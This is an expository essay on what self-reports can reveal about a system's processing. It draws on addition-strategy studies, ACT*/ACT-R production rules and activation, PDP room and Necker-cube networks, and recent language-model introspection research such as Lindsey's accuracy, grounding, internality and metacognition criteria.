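# Introspective access in ACT* and connectionist models: what a system's self-reports can reveal about its own processing

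## What a self-report must do to reveal processing

A self-report is a statement that a system makes about its own states, knowledge or processing. Psychologists rely on self-reports in surveys and interviews, and language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them when users ask. Some self-reports come from introspective access, a route by which an internal state shapes a report about that state without the system first observing its own behaviour. Others can sound exactly the same but are confabulations, sincere or fluent accounts of the system's processing that the processing did not produce.

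When a woman adds 4 and 3 in her head and says "seven", a friend might ask how she did it. Her answer could describe the result, 7. It could describe the intermediate contents, which are whatever she had in mind on the way to the result, such as 5 and 6 if she counted up from 4. Or it could describe the process that took her from one content to the next, which is what the friend wants to know.

*The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* describes what a person has to do to solve 9 + 4 by counting on. They have to store the first number, raise the total with each step through 10, 11, 12 and 13, and keep track of how many steps they have taken. Somebody who recites those numbers has reported only contents. The recital leaves out whatever made 11 follow 10 and whatever stopped the count after four steps, and "counting" is a label that the speaker or the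 listener puts on the sequence. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this gap between content and process the basis of a famous attack on self-reports.

### Four sources of a correct-sounding answer

Suppose the woman says "I just remembered it" and is right. She could still have arrived at this report in several ways. She may have access to the state, so that the act of remembering itself shaped what she said. She may have inferred it from her own behaviour, because the answer came quickly and she didn't move her lips or count on her fingers. She may be applying a general theory of how people do such tasks, roughly that adults know small sums by heart, which she could apply just as well to a stranger. Or she may be repeating a memorised self-description, such as "I know my number facts", that a teacher once drilled into her.

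In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use*, experimenters watched children add and asked them how they got their answers. When a child counted on their fingers but claimed to have just known the answer, the experimenters recorded finger counting. When they saw no sign of a strategy, they relied on the child's explanation, and they classified "I used my brain", "I guessed" and "Someone told me" as retrieval from memory. This rule is sensible, but it shows that an explanation may have little to do with the process it is classified under.

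All four sources can produce the same true sentence, so checking the sentence against the facts will not show which one produced it. The sources can be told apart only when the facts change. On a day when the woman counts instead of remembering the answer, her theory and her memorised line will still produce "I just remembered it".

It is unclear whether most adults who say they retrieved the answer to a simple addition actually did so. Participants in *Give or Take*, a 2025 study of language and arithmetic, reported retrieving the answer in 62.83% of additions, counting in 23.72% and transforming the problem in 9.58%. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) timed 90 adults on all 81 additions of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. It collected strategy reports in a separate session afterwards, because earlier work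 had found that asking people about their strategies changes the strategies they use. The main analyses covered the people who reported retrieving every one of the very small sums. On the simplest retrieval account, the size of the numbers should hardly affect these people's response times, but their times rose linearly with size, as if they were stepping through a sequence. The rise appeared only for numbers from 1 to 4; times for the other small sums were compatible with retrieval.

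Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that adults run a practised counting procedure so fast that they become aware only of its answer and take it for a memory. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, response times grew by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the sum. First graders who add by counting up from one of the numbers need roughly 410 milliseconds per step. Groen and Parkman found a 20-millisecond slope in adults in 1972 and judged it implausibly fast for counting.

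Other psychologists explain the slope without counting. Children practise larger sums less, so their memories of those sums may be weaker and slower to retrieve, or similar sums may interfere with one another. Chen and Campbell reviewed the evidence in 2018 and saw no reason to abandon the retrieval account. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that Chen and Campbell had reached some of their conclusions by excluding problems essential to the argument. The dispute remains open, and participants' reports cannot settle it because, on the fast-counting account, people would say "I retrieved it" whether they had retrieved the answer or counted.

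If the fast-counting account is right, the same people gave the same report for two different processes, counting for the smallest numbers and retrieval for larger ones, and noticed no difference. This is a problem for grading self-reports by accuracy, because the score would depend mostly on which sums the experimenter chose.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Research on language models provides the most useful list of requirements for self-reports beyond accuracy. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which developers use, among other things, to determine how a model describes itself. Both kinds of training can produce self-reports that don't depend on introspective access. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language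 Models* that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate whether or not it introspects.

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, considers a model introspectively aware of some aspect of its internal state only if its description of that aspect meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. He states these criteria for models, but they also apply to the woman and her sum.

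Accuracy requires that the description be true. If someone counted to get an answer, the report "I just remembered it" is inaccurate. Lindsey mentions that models can also misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate.

Grounding means that the description causally depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the description. The woman's report is grounded only if she would have reported counting had she counted this time. A stock phrase fails that test even when it is true. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the type of network most such models use) because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting how it is built. The adults in the addition experiment may be a subtler case. Their "I retrieved it" may depend on how quickly the answer arrived, so that they would report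 counting if the process were slow. But a very fast count would also feel like retrieval, so the report would be grounded in speed and not in the process it names.

Fine-tuning can create a similar gap in a model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of models to report on internal signals led to "causal bypass", in which the reports did not causally depend on the state they were supposed to describe.

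Internality excludes reports that depend on the state only through the system's own outputs. If the woman hears herself mutter "five, six, seven" and concludes that she counted, her report is accurate, and it is grounded because she would not have muttered without counting. By Lindsey's standard it is still not introspection, because the friend also heard the muttering and could have drawn the same conclusion. The same applies to a model that rereads its earlier replies and infers that a user has manipulated it.

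The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to pin down. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating its network to push it towards the word "love". The question naturally leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is correct and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered the thought before producing the word. The criterion therefore requires the system to form an internal representation of the state as a state, before or during the report. In the arithmetic case, if a friend interrupts the woman mid-count and asks what is in her mind, she may answer "six", which is just the running total spoken aloud. To answer whether she is counting, she needs some representation of the fact that she is counting.

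Lindsey relies on the second sort of question in his concept injection experiments, in which he adds the activation pattern for a chosen concept to a model's internal activity and asks the model what it notices. He grants that they give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt all four criteria and use them to answer critics who see only generic anomaly detection in such results. They count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the report meets the grounding and internality criteria and does more than put the change straight into words.

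Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less strict, "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They count as introspective a case in which a model seemed to infer its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, from text it had just written. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would also count a person who reads a thermometer to answer a question about their own state. They require privileged self-access, meaning that the system gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

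The woman's report does poorly by that measure. If she always says she remembered it, a bystander who knows nothing about her can guess "you remembered it" every time and be right exactly as often as she is. A report that an outsider could have produced may still be useful in practice, as Lindsey says of inference from one's own outputs, but it gives the listener no information about the process that they could not have got without asking. The stricter standard is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a system's account of its own processing.

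### Access and experience

None of these criteria settles whether a system has experiences. An engineer could make a calculator print a log of the operations it has just carried out. The log would be accurate and would change if the operations changed, but hardly anyone would take it as a sign that the calculator feels something. The woman may vividly experience the answer popping into her head and still be wrong about what put it there. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience out of his inquiry, and Comşa and Shanahan chose a definition that avoids the contested philosophical notions of immediacy and self-presence. Introspective access concerns which information can shape a report, and one can study that without a theory of consciousness.

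### Two theories of what there is to report

Which information can shape a report depends on the system's cognitive architecture, a theory of the fixed memories and mechanisms with which a mind or program carries out its tasks. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, take the idea from computing, where the hardware stays the same while the programs change. They warn that an architecture's contribution to behaviour is hard to see because the programs it runs obscure it. Their list of ten requirements that could shape the human architecture ends with self-awareness and a sense of self.

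In architectures that use explicit symbols and rules, working memory is the currently active information that the system's processes can use. For the woman in mid-count, it would hold the running total and a tally of the steps taken. A production rule is an if-then unit that acts when its condition matches the contents of working memory. One such rule for counting on might be "If the goal is to add by counting and steps remain, move the total to the next number and add one to the tally." The total and the tally are contents of working memory, whereas the rule is part of the process and can operate without ever appearing there.

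Anderson's *The Architecture of Cognition* (1983) presents ACT* (Adaptive Control of Thought, pronounced "ACT-star") as a theory in which one set of principles underlies language, mathematics, problem solving and the rest of higher cognition. ACT* has one long-term memory for facts and another for production rules, which act on whatever facts and perceptions are active in working memory.

Connectionist theories start from networks. A unit is a simple processing element that receives signals from other units and sends signals on. An activation pattern is the set of momentary activity levels across a network's units, while a connection weight is the lasting strength of the link between two units. In the simplest models, the activity $a_j$ of a unit is a weighted sum of the activities of the units that feed into it:

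$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from unit $i$ to unit $j$. Learning consists in changing the weights. A network that adds would hold "4 + 3" as a passing activation pattern, and whatever it had learned about addition would sit in its weights.

Parallel distributed processing (PDP) is the family of network models that Rumelhart, McClelland and their research group set out in the two volumes of *Parallel distributed processing* (1986). In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton contrast PDP directly with ACT*. They say that learning in their models does not aim at explicit rules and produces only connection weights that let the network behave as though it knew the rules.

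Language models are also networks of units and weights, though far larger ones. Their activation patterns change with every word they process, but their weights stay fixed after training and fine-tuning.

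## What ACT* makes available for report and what it hides

In ACT*, speaking is an action, so every self-report has to come from a production rule, which can act only when its condition matches something in working memory. A person built like ACT* could therefore report only what is in working memory or what they can bring there from long-term memory. This is an inference from the architecture, since Anderson developed the theory mainly to explain memory, problem solving and skill. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, psychologists who studied thinking aloud, based their theory of verbal reports on much the same link between working memory and speech.

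ACT* stores facts, such as 4 + 8 = 12, in declarative memory and rules for how to do things in production memory. Once a fact enters working memory, many different processes can use it. The rules are procedural knowledge and cannot enter working memory in this way. According to Taatgen's *Explicit Learning in ACT-R*, a chapter on the theory's successor, an essential property of procedural memory is that it has no direct access to its own contents.

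### One column of an addition problem

Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) described the version of ACT that came just before ACT*. Its first example uses twelve rules, P1 to P12, to add 614, 438 and 683 column by column. The system finishes the rightmost column (4, 8 and 3) in nine steps.

| Step | Rule that acts (never in working memory) | Change in working memory (available for report) |
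|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 starts the problem | Goal of going through the columns |
| 2 | P2 picks the rightmost column | Goal of going down that column; running total of 0 |
| 3 | P6 picks the top row | Goal of adding 4 |
| 4 | P10 adds a digit to a one-digit total | Running total of 4; the goal of adding 4 disappears |
| 5 | P7 moves to the next row | Goal of adding 8 |
| 6 | P10 adds a digit to a one-digit total | Running total of 12; the goal of adding 8 disappears |
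| 7 | P7 moves to the next row | Goal of adding 3 |
| 8 | P11 adds a digit to a longer total | Running total of 15; the goal of adding 3 disappears |
| 9 | P9 writes 5 and finishes the column | Carry of 1; the goal of going down the column disappears |

Someone thinking aloud while doing this might say "4, and 8 is 12, and 3 is 15, write 5, carry 1". Working memory holds the goals and running totals. It also holds the addition facts, because P10 can match at step 6 only if the fact 4 + 8 = 12 is active.

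The rules are missing from this monologue, and the speaker could not add them by trying harder. The speaker would probably describe steps 6 and 8 the same way, as adding the next digit, although the model uses a different rule for each. P10 works only when the total has a single digit. P11 splits 12 into a 1 and a 2, adds 3 to the 2, and puts the 1 back in front, provided the sum is below 10. The 1 and the 2 are values of the rule's variables, which lose their values as soon as the rule has acted. A very attentive person might notice the fact 2 + 3 = 5 in working memory and conclude that they must have split the 12, but they would be inferring the process from the contents of working memory.

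What can be reported also depends on when the question is asked. After step 9, the goals of adding 4, 8 and 3 are gone, but working memory still holds the carry and a mark that the column is finished. If a friend now asks "How did you get the 5?", the answer will probably be a reconstruction, though it may well be correct because the digits are still on the page.

The 1976 version of ACT offered less to report because it tracked its place in a task with control variables. By 1982 Anderson had replaced these with goals, which he called meaningful assertions, in contrast to the earlier arbitrary nodes. He made the change partly because meaningful goals made new rules easier to learn, but it also put something into working memory that a person could express in words.

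### Rule strength

Sometimes two rules match the same contents of working memory. Anderson's example is the plural of "man". One rule produces "men" when the goal is the plural of "man", and another adds an "s" when the goal is the plural of any noun. The first rule is more specific, so it takes precedence, but only if the system selects it in time. That depends on the rule's strength, a number that reflects how often the system has applied the rule successfully. For a rule of strength $s$, the expected selection time is

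$$E(T) = \frac{a}{s}$$

where $a$ is a constant. The system then needs a further fixed time to test the rule and apply it. The general rule wins if the system finishes applying it before it selects the exception.

Anderson assumed that selection times follow an exponential distribution. If the two rules' selection times are also independent, the probability that a child says "mans" works out as

$$P(\text{mans}) = \frac{s_g}{s_g + s_e}\, e^{-s_e t/a}$$

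where $s_g$ and $s_e$ are the strengths of the general rule and the exception, and $t$ is the time for testing and applying the general rule. To take some invented values, let $a$ be 1 second, $t$ 0.1 seconds, $s_g$ 10 and $s_e$ 2. The expected selection times are then 0.1 seconds for the general rule and 0.5 seconds for the exception, and the child says "mans" about 68% of the time. If practice raises the strength of the exception to 20, this falls to about 5%.

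The child may say "men" on Monday and "mans" on Tuesday with the same goal in working memory. If a parent asks why, the child has no information to answer with, because the word depends on a competition between rules, and neither the competition nor the rules' strengths ever enter working memory. The child could notice that the word came slowly, but a slow answer can have many causes.

The formula for $E(T)$ comes from the 1982 paper. According to *ACT* (Anderson, 1996), ACT* added neurally plausible assumptions about how a brain might implement such a system, so the exact formula may not carry over. The conclusion about reports requires only that some quantity affects which rule acts and that no rule can read it.

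### A geometry student before and after practice

Anderson claims that beginners at first learn only facts about a skill, not rules like P1 to P12. General problem-solving rules then use these facts as data, much as an interpreter uses a computer program. The facts have to stay in working memory while this goes on, and beginners often repeat them aloud.

Anderson drew much of his evidence from high-school students who were learning to write geometry proofs. In one exercise, three students had to give a reason for each line of a proof. His model of this task first checks whether the line is one of the givens, the facts stated in the problem, and tries a definition only if it isn't. One student said aloud that they had tried the givens and failed. The other two didn't report this, and Anderson allowed that they might have considered the givens implicitly. That seems fair, but it makes the protocols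 better evidence that a step happened than that it didn't.

He also followed a student through a series of exercises on the side-angle-side postulate, by which two triangles are congruent if two sides and the included angle of one are congruent to the corresponding parts of the other. On the first problem that needed the postulate, the student read parts of it aloud, went back to check the wording, took long pauses between remarks and matched the sides one pair at a time. The student didn't see at first where two right angles fitted in, then worked out that they were the included angles.

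The student then solved four more problems, two with this postulate and two with the side-side-side postulate. On the next problem he said he would "take a guess", mentioned one pair of angles and named side-angle-side. Anderson notes that the student was now faster, no longer rehearsed the postulate aloud, and appeared to match it in a single step instead of piece by piece.

Anderson takes the missing rehearsal as evidence that the student was no longer calling the postulate into working memory. This is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one student, who may not have said everything he was thinking. He also said that side-angle-side was what "they are getting to", and the last few exercises had all required one of two postulates, so he may have worked out which one the exercise was meant to practise. If Anderson is right, the student applied a rule he had acquired through practice,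 and misdescribed it as a guess because his working memory held no record of where the answer came from.

### Dialling Mary's number

Anderson attributes the three changes to knowledge compilation, which turns the step-by-step use of facts into production rules that act directly. He illustrates its two parts, composition and proceduralization, with a telephone number, 432-2815.

| Stage | What the rules do | What has to be in working memory |
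|---|---|---|
| At first | One rule dials the first digit of any number; another dials the digit after the last one | The goal and the digits |
| After composition | One rule dials the first two digits of any number | The goal and the digits |
| After proceduralization | One rule dials 4 and then 3 when the goal is to dial Mary's number | The goal |
| After more of both | One rule dials 432-2815 when the goal is to dial Mary's number | The goal |

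Composition merges rules that act one after another into a single rule with the same effect, but the system still has to retrieve the digits from long-term memory. Proceduralization removes that need by writing the values of the variables, here 4 and 3, into the rule and deleting the conditions that looked them up. In Anderson's computer implementation, composition halves the number of rules each time the system repeats a problem, so the rules for a seven-digit number would collapse into one after about three repetitions. Working memory limits how large a composed rule can be, because a rule can't match if its condition doesn't fit there.

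Composition can remove goals as well as steps. In one of Anderson's arithmetic examples, one rule sets the goal of adding a digit to the running total and another finds the sum. The composed rule goes directly to the sum and skips the intermediate goal. Practice therefore removes contents that a beginner would have mentioned. Composition accounts for the speedup and the one-step application, and proceduralization accounts for the loss of verbal rehearsal.

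A compiled rule may also respond to something the person using it would never think of. The first version of composition merged any two rules that acted in succession. If a child heard the teacher's footsteps halfway through a sum, the footsteps could become part of the condition of an arithmetic rule. The child would then save a step whenever the teacher approached, without knowing why. Anderson considered such rules harmless but useless, and proposed composing only rules linked through their goals.

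Compilation should affect response times as well as what people say. In the Sternberg task, participants judge whether an item (the probe) belongs to a small set they have memorised, and they take longer when the set is larger. Briggs and Blaha found in 1969 that this effect can diminish with practice. On Anderson's account, participants at first must keep the whole set active in working memory. If they practise long enough with the set A, J and N, they acquire a separate rule for each letter, such as "If the probe is a J, say yes", and set size no longer affects their response times. Anderson acknowledged that there were other explanations, but if his is correct, a participant who says "I compared it with the letters I was remembering" could be right in the first session and wrong in the last, and the experimenter could tell from the response times.

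### The fact that survives

Anderson noted in his 1976 book that people develop special procedures for dialling numbers they use often. In the 1982 paper he added that some people lose declarative access to such a number, so they can't report it without dialling. He suspected that they had stopped using the declarative fact and forgotten it, since compilation itself leaves the fact in place.

If so, many people will have both the fact and the rule. Someone may therefore correctly recite knowledge that no longer drives what they do, although Anderson doesn't draw this conclusion. Suppose Mary's number changes to 432-2816. Her friend learns the new number and recites it when asked, but then dials 432-2815. The friend uses the fact to recite the number and the rule to dial it. Before the change, the friend would have recited the right number with no sign of a problem. But even then the report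 wasn't grounded in the rule, because a different rule would not have changed what the friend said.

The fact and the rule can also come to differ without any change in the world. After compilation, ACT continues to generalise some rules to new cases, restrict others that apply too widely and strengthen those that succeed, but these adjustments leave the original fact unchanged. A geometry teacher might quote the side-angle-side postulate word for word while recognising suitable triangles by features that the postulate doesn't mention. If a student asks how the teacher spotted them, the teacher will think of the postulate.

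### Why facts don't turn directly into rules

An older version of the theory had a quicker way to learn. Anderson, Kline and Beasley (1978), in *A Theory of the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, listed five mechanisms for learning skills: designation, strengthening, generalization, discrimination and composition. Designation let one production rule create another. The system could assemble any structure in working memory and turn it into a rule in a single action, so a person could hear an instruction and immediately have a rule for carrying it out.

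Anderson later agreed with critics, including the psychologist Donald Norman, that designation was too powerful to be human. If people had this ability, participants in the Sternberg task could create a rule for each letter as soon as they heard the set. The size of the set would then not affect response time even on the first trial, but it does.

He also thought direct conversion would be dangerous, because rules control behaviour. He imagines telling a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." As a production rule, this would stop the child from ever trying to achieve anything, but as a fact it would do little damage, because the child would soon find a contradiction and mark it as false.

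A third reason is that a new rule has to fit in with the order in which existing rules take control, and Anderson says that people do not understand their own flow of control well enough to write such rules for themselves. He adds that teachers understand their students' flow of control just as poorly, which is one reason instruction so often fails.

Anderson had kept designation because he saw no other way to build a theory of learning. Composition was already on the 1978 list, but it only merges existing rules. Proceduralization gradually builds facts into rules as the system uses them, which composition could not do. In his 1976 book, Anderson had written that learning procedures had "no real parallel" in learning facts, but by 1982 he held that knowledge in a new domain always starts out as facts.

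If every skill begins with facts, as ACT* claims, there should be a period in which the learner can state them, even if an expert no longer can. Skills that people seem to acquire without ever being able to say anything useful about them are therefore a problem for the theory. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, went further and rejected the idea that skilled intuition is a set of compiled rules.

The facts a learner starts with also need not describe the eventual rule. ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, learns rules from examples. Anderson describes a student who sees an equation like 3x + 7 = 13 turn into 3x = 6. The system maps 3x onto 3x, searches for a fact that connects 7 and 13 with 6, finds 7 + 6 = 13, and forms a rule for similar equations. This process doesn't require a statement such as "Subtract the number from both sides". A student who later gives that explanation may have got it from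 a teacher, and may be accurately describing a rule they learned another way.

### Buffers and hidden quantities in ACT-R

ACT-R keeps the division between facts and rules but is more explicit about what the rules can respond to. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which separate modules handle vision, hand movements, memory for facts and current goals. Each module puts its results in a buffer, a small store that holds one chunk, which is ACT-R's unit of declarative knowledge. Production rules respond only to the buffers.

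Anderson and colleagues connect this restriction to awareness, writing that people are aware only of the object they are attending to in their visual field and the fact they have just retrieved from long-term memory. This claim about experience goes beyond what the architecture requires, but the limit on report follows from the architecture even if the claim is wrong.

ACT-R also runs much faster than anyone can talk. One production rule fires about every 50 milliseconds, or up to 20 per second, while people speak two or three words per second. A spoken commentary would have to leave out most of the changes in the buffers, even if the speaker noticed all of them.

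The counterpart of rule strength for facts is activation, which determines how quickly and how reliably the system retrieves a chunk. The activation of chunk $i$ is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

where $B_i$ reflects how often and how recently the system has used the chunk, $W_j$ is the attention that element $j$ of the current goal receives, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between that element and the chunk. The retrieval time is $F e^{-A_i}$, where $F$ is a constant.

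Pirolli and Anderson (1985) had people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. The more sentences a person or place appears in, the weaker its association with each of them. With the values that Anderson and colleagues use, retrieval takes about twice as long when the hippie and the park each appear in three sentences as when each appears in one. Participants did respond more slowly when the person and place each appeared in three. They could report the sentence, and perhaps that it took a moment to recognise, but in ACT-R they have no way to read off the strength of an association.

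In Anderson and colleagues' account, explicit memories are chunks that a person can retrieve and inspect, while implicit memory effects come from the activation processes that make chunks more or less available. Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen, in *ACT-R Symposium*, similarly distinguish a symbolic level, which contains the chunks and rules, from a subsymbolic level, which contains the numerical quantities underlying them. They say that changes in these quantities produce no new conscious knowledge and only make existing knowledge more available.

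On Taatgen's account, the system has no direct access to its production rules, even though they are symbolic. Being symbolic rather than subsymbolic is therefore not enough to make something reportable.

| | Facts | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic level | Chunks: the system can retrieve them, so a person can report them | Production rules: they act, but the system cannot inspect them |
| Subsymbolic level | Activation: affects the speed and success of retrieval | Expected utility: affects which rule the system chooses |

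Expected utility is ACT-R's estimate of how worthwhile a rule is, based on its record of success and the effort it takes. In one application that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants guess which of two buttons will light up, and one button lights up 90% of the time. The model has one rule for each button. As one rule succeeds more often, its utility rises and the model chooses it more often. The model could do this without storing the fact that one button lights up more often.

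The word "implicit" also has more than one meaning. Lebiere and colleagues define implicit learning as a by-product of ACT-R's mechanisms, and explicit learning as the result of a goal to learn something. ACT-R automatically stores each completed goal as a chunk, usually together with its solution. By their definition this is implicit learning, but it produces a fact that the system can retrieve. Their model of people running a simulated sugar factory relies on this process. *Implicit and explicit learning in a hybrid architecture of cognition* (Lebiere and Wallach, 1999) instead explains explicit learning as acquiring new symbolic knowledge. A new production rule would presumably count, even though nobody could inspect it. So a person may be able to report something they learned implicitly but not something they learned explicitly.

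ACT-R has one process that resembles asking oneself "How did I do that?". After solving a difficult problem, the system can set a goal of understanding the solution, for example by recording which fact it retrieved or which subgoal it set. It stores this record as a chunk called a dependency and compiles it into a new rule, so the explanation helps to cause later behaviour instead of describing it afterwards. The explanation need not come from introspection, since Taatgen notes that a parent or teacher may supply a dependency.

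An experiment by Anderson and Fincham (1994) shows how hard it can be to tell a rule from a fact about the rule. Participants memorised sentences such as "Hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1". They then learned that each sentence was an example of a rule, here "add two days and subtract two hours", and used the rules to predict one game from the other. In the ACT-R model that Lebiere and colleagues describe, a participant can answer by analogy with the original sentence, by retrieving a summary such as "Hockey day +2", by using a production rule or by remembering an earlier answer. The model can learn the production rule only if it already has the summary in memory. A participant who says "For hockey I add two days" could therefore be reporting the summary while using the production rule to answer.

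Response times give some indication of whether participants used the production rule or the summary. The production rule works in only one direction, from the first game to the second or the reverse, whereas the summary works in both. On the fourth day, participants took an average of 8.9 seconds to answer questions in the direction they had practised, 10.9 seconds in the opposite direction and 13 seconds for sports they had not practised. The model's times were 8.4, 9.3 and 16 seconds. The difference between the practised and opposite directions suggests that participants relied partly on production rules, whatever they said about adding two days.

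Lebiere and colleagues also say that the model matches participants' reports of whether they used a rule or an example on a given trial, although they give no figures. ACT-R can explain how participants might know this. When they remember an earlier answer, they retrieve the example as a chunk and can report it. A production rule supplies the answer without retrieving an example, so a participant could notice that no example came to mind and correctly conclude that they must have used the rule, without any access to the rule itself.

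## What a connectionist network makes available for report and what it hides

Unlike ACT*, a connectionist network has no separate stores for facts and rules. Its units affect one another only through their activity, so anything the network reported would have to come from its activation pattern. The weights shape every pattern, but different weights can produce the same one.

### A bed, a dresser and an oven

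A simple network might have three units, which stand for the presence of a bed, a dresser and an oven in a room. Bedrooms often have dressers, so the weight between the bed and dresser units is +2. Ovens are seldom in the same room as either, so the bed–oven weight is −3 and the dresser–oven weight is −2. Each weight is the same in both directions.

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' activities, as before, and adds any input $e_j$ from outside the network:

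$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i + e_j$$

This total determines the unit's new activity. In the simplest version, a unit switches on (1) if the total is above zero and off (0) otherwise, and the units update one at a time.

Suppose an experimenter holds the bed unit on, to represent the information that the room has a bed, and the other two units are initially off. The dresser unit receives 2 from the bed unit and nothing from the oven unit, so it switches on. The oven unit then receives −3 from the bed unit and −2 from the dresser unit, so it stays off. Further updates change nothing. The network has settled, meaning that its activity has reached a stable pattern that fits its input.

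Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter of the 1986 PDP volumes, describe settling as a climb towards a better fit. They measure the fit of a whole pattern by its goodness:

$$G = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, a_i a_j + \sum_i e_i a_i$$

The first sum adds the weight between each pair of units that are both on, counting each pair once. Switching unit $j$ on changes $G$ by $\text{net}_j$, so a unit that switches on only when this total is positive can never make the fit worse. Each unit responds to its own total without calculating $G$, and the overall fit improves as a by-product.

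With the bed unit held on and no other outside input, the network has four possible states:

| Dresser | Oven | Goodness if the bed–dresser weight is +2 | Goodness if it is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2 | 1 |
| Off | On | −3 | −3 |
| On | On | −3 | −4 |

The network settles with the dresser unit on and the oven unit off whether the bed–dresser weight is +2 or +1. Someone whose knowledge of bedrooms took this form could report that the room probably has a dresser and no oven. But they could not infer from the settled pattern how strongly they associated beds with dressers, because the pattern is the same for both weights. Any figure they gave would therefore fail Lindsey's grounding criterion.

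The weight does matter in other situations. Suppose the dresser unit also receives an outside input of −1.5, representing weak evidence that there is no dresser. With a weight of +2 the total is 0.5 and the unit still switches on, but with a weight of +1 the total is −0.5 and the unit stays off. An observer could therefore estimate the weight by trying different inputs. The person could do the same in imagination, but they would be learning about their knowledge from its effects, as the observer would.

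Timing could also give something away. The units in the 1986 chapter change gradually. When the total is positive, the new activity is

$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) + \text{net}_j(t)\,\bigl(1 - a_j(t)\bigr)$$

If all the weights are a tenth of those above, the dresser unit needs 11 updates to pass an activity of 0.9 with the stronger weight and 22 with the weaker one. A person might notice that the dresser came to mind slowly, but slowness can have many causes, as with the child who says "mans" in ACT*.

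A settled pattern can also hide why the network settled one way rather than another. Rumelhart and colleagues illustrate settling with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either left or right. Their network has 16 units, eight for each interpretation. Units support others in the same interpretation and suppress their rivals. The simulation updates units in random order and typically ends with one group of eight fully on and the other fully off. The drawing and the weights are the same on every run, so the outcome depends on which units happen to update early, and the final pattern doesn't record that order. The chapter says the network isn't a serious account of how people see the cube, but someone who did see it this way could not say why it faced left.

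### The room network

The chapter's larger example has 40 units, one for each descriptor of a room, such as "ceiling", "oven", "sofa" and "very small". Rumelhart and colleagues asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms and to judge which descriptors applied. This gave 80 descriptions, 16 for each type of room. They adjusted some of the data to bring out particular points and didn't treat the exercise as a formal experiment. The network therefore shows what a system of this kind can do, but is not evidence of how people remember rooms.

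They calculated the weights from how often descriptors occurred together, instead of training the network:

$$w_{ij} = \ln \frac{p(\text{both})\; p(\text{neither})}{p(i \text{ only})\; p(j \text{ only})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that "oven" and "toaster" both apply to 12 of the 80 rooms and neither applies to 64, while two rooms have only an oven and two have only a toaster. The weight is $\ln(12 \times 64 / (2 \times 2))$, or about 5.3. Descriptors that vary independently get a weight of zero, and those that tend to exclude each other get a negative weight. The weight summarizes all 80 rooms, but nobody could recover any particular room from it.

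When the experimenters kept the units for "ceiling" and "oven" on, "coffee cup" came on weakly, followed by "sink" and "refrigerator". The units for a small room, a toaster and a coffee pot came on next, and the network ended with a typical kitchen that also had a stove, a cupboard, a clock and a telephone. The 40 units have $2^{40}$ possible on-off patterns, about a trillion, but when the experimenters kept a single descriptor such as "oven" on, the network always settled into one of five patterns, one for each type of room.

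The room network has no kitchen unit and no list of kitchen contents. Its kitchen exists only as a pattern that the weights produce in response to suitable input, and this pattern fills in the missing items. Psychologists call a bundle of knowledge about a typical case a schema. In most earlier theories, schemas are stored in memory and retrieved when needed, but in the room network, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "nothing stored corresponds very closely to a schema".

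When the "bed" and "sofa" units are both held on, the network settles on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, although its usual bedroom is medium-sized. Suppose somebody imagines this room and a friend asks why they put in a fireplace. They might answer that large bedrooms tend to have one. This describes the network's behaviour fairly well, but the network stores no statement about large bedrooms. The fireplace unit came on because of its total input from all the other active units, many of which the answer leaves out.

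The room network makes reporting look easier than it would be in a more realistic network, because each descriptor has its own unit. The chapter acknowledges that this is a simplification and that a television, for example, would more realistically be a pattern over many units. In the room network, a person could correctly describe a single weight by saying "ovens go with toasters". If ovens and toasters were each patterns over hundreds of units, no single weight would correspond to that sentence.

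### Stable patterns and awareness

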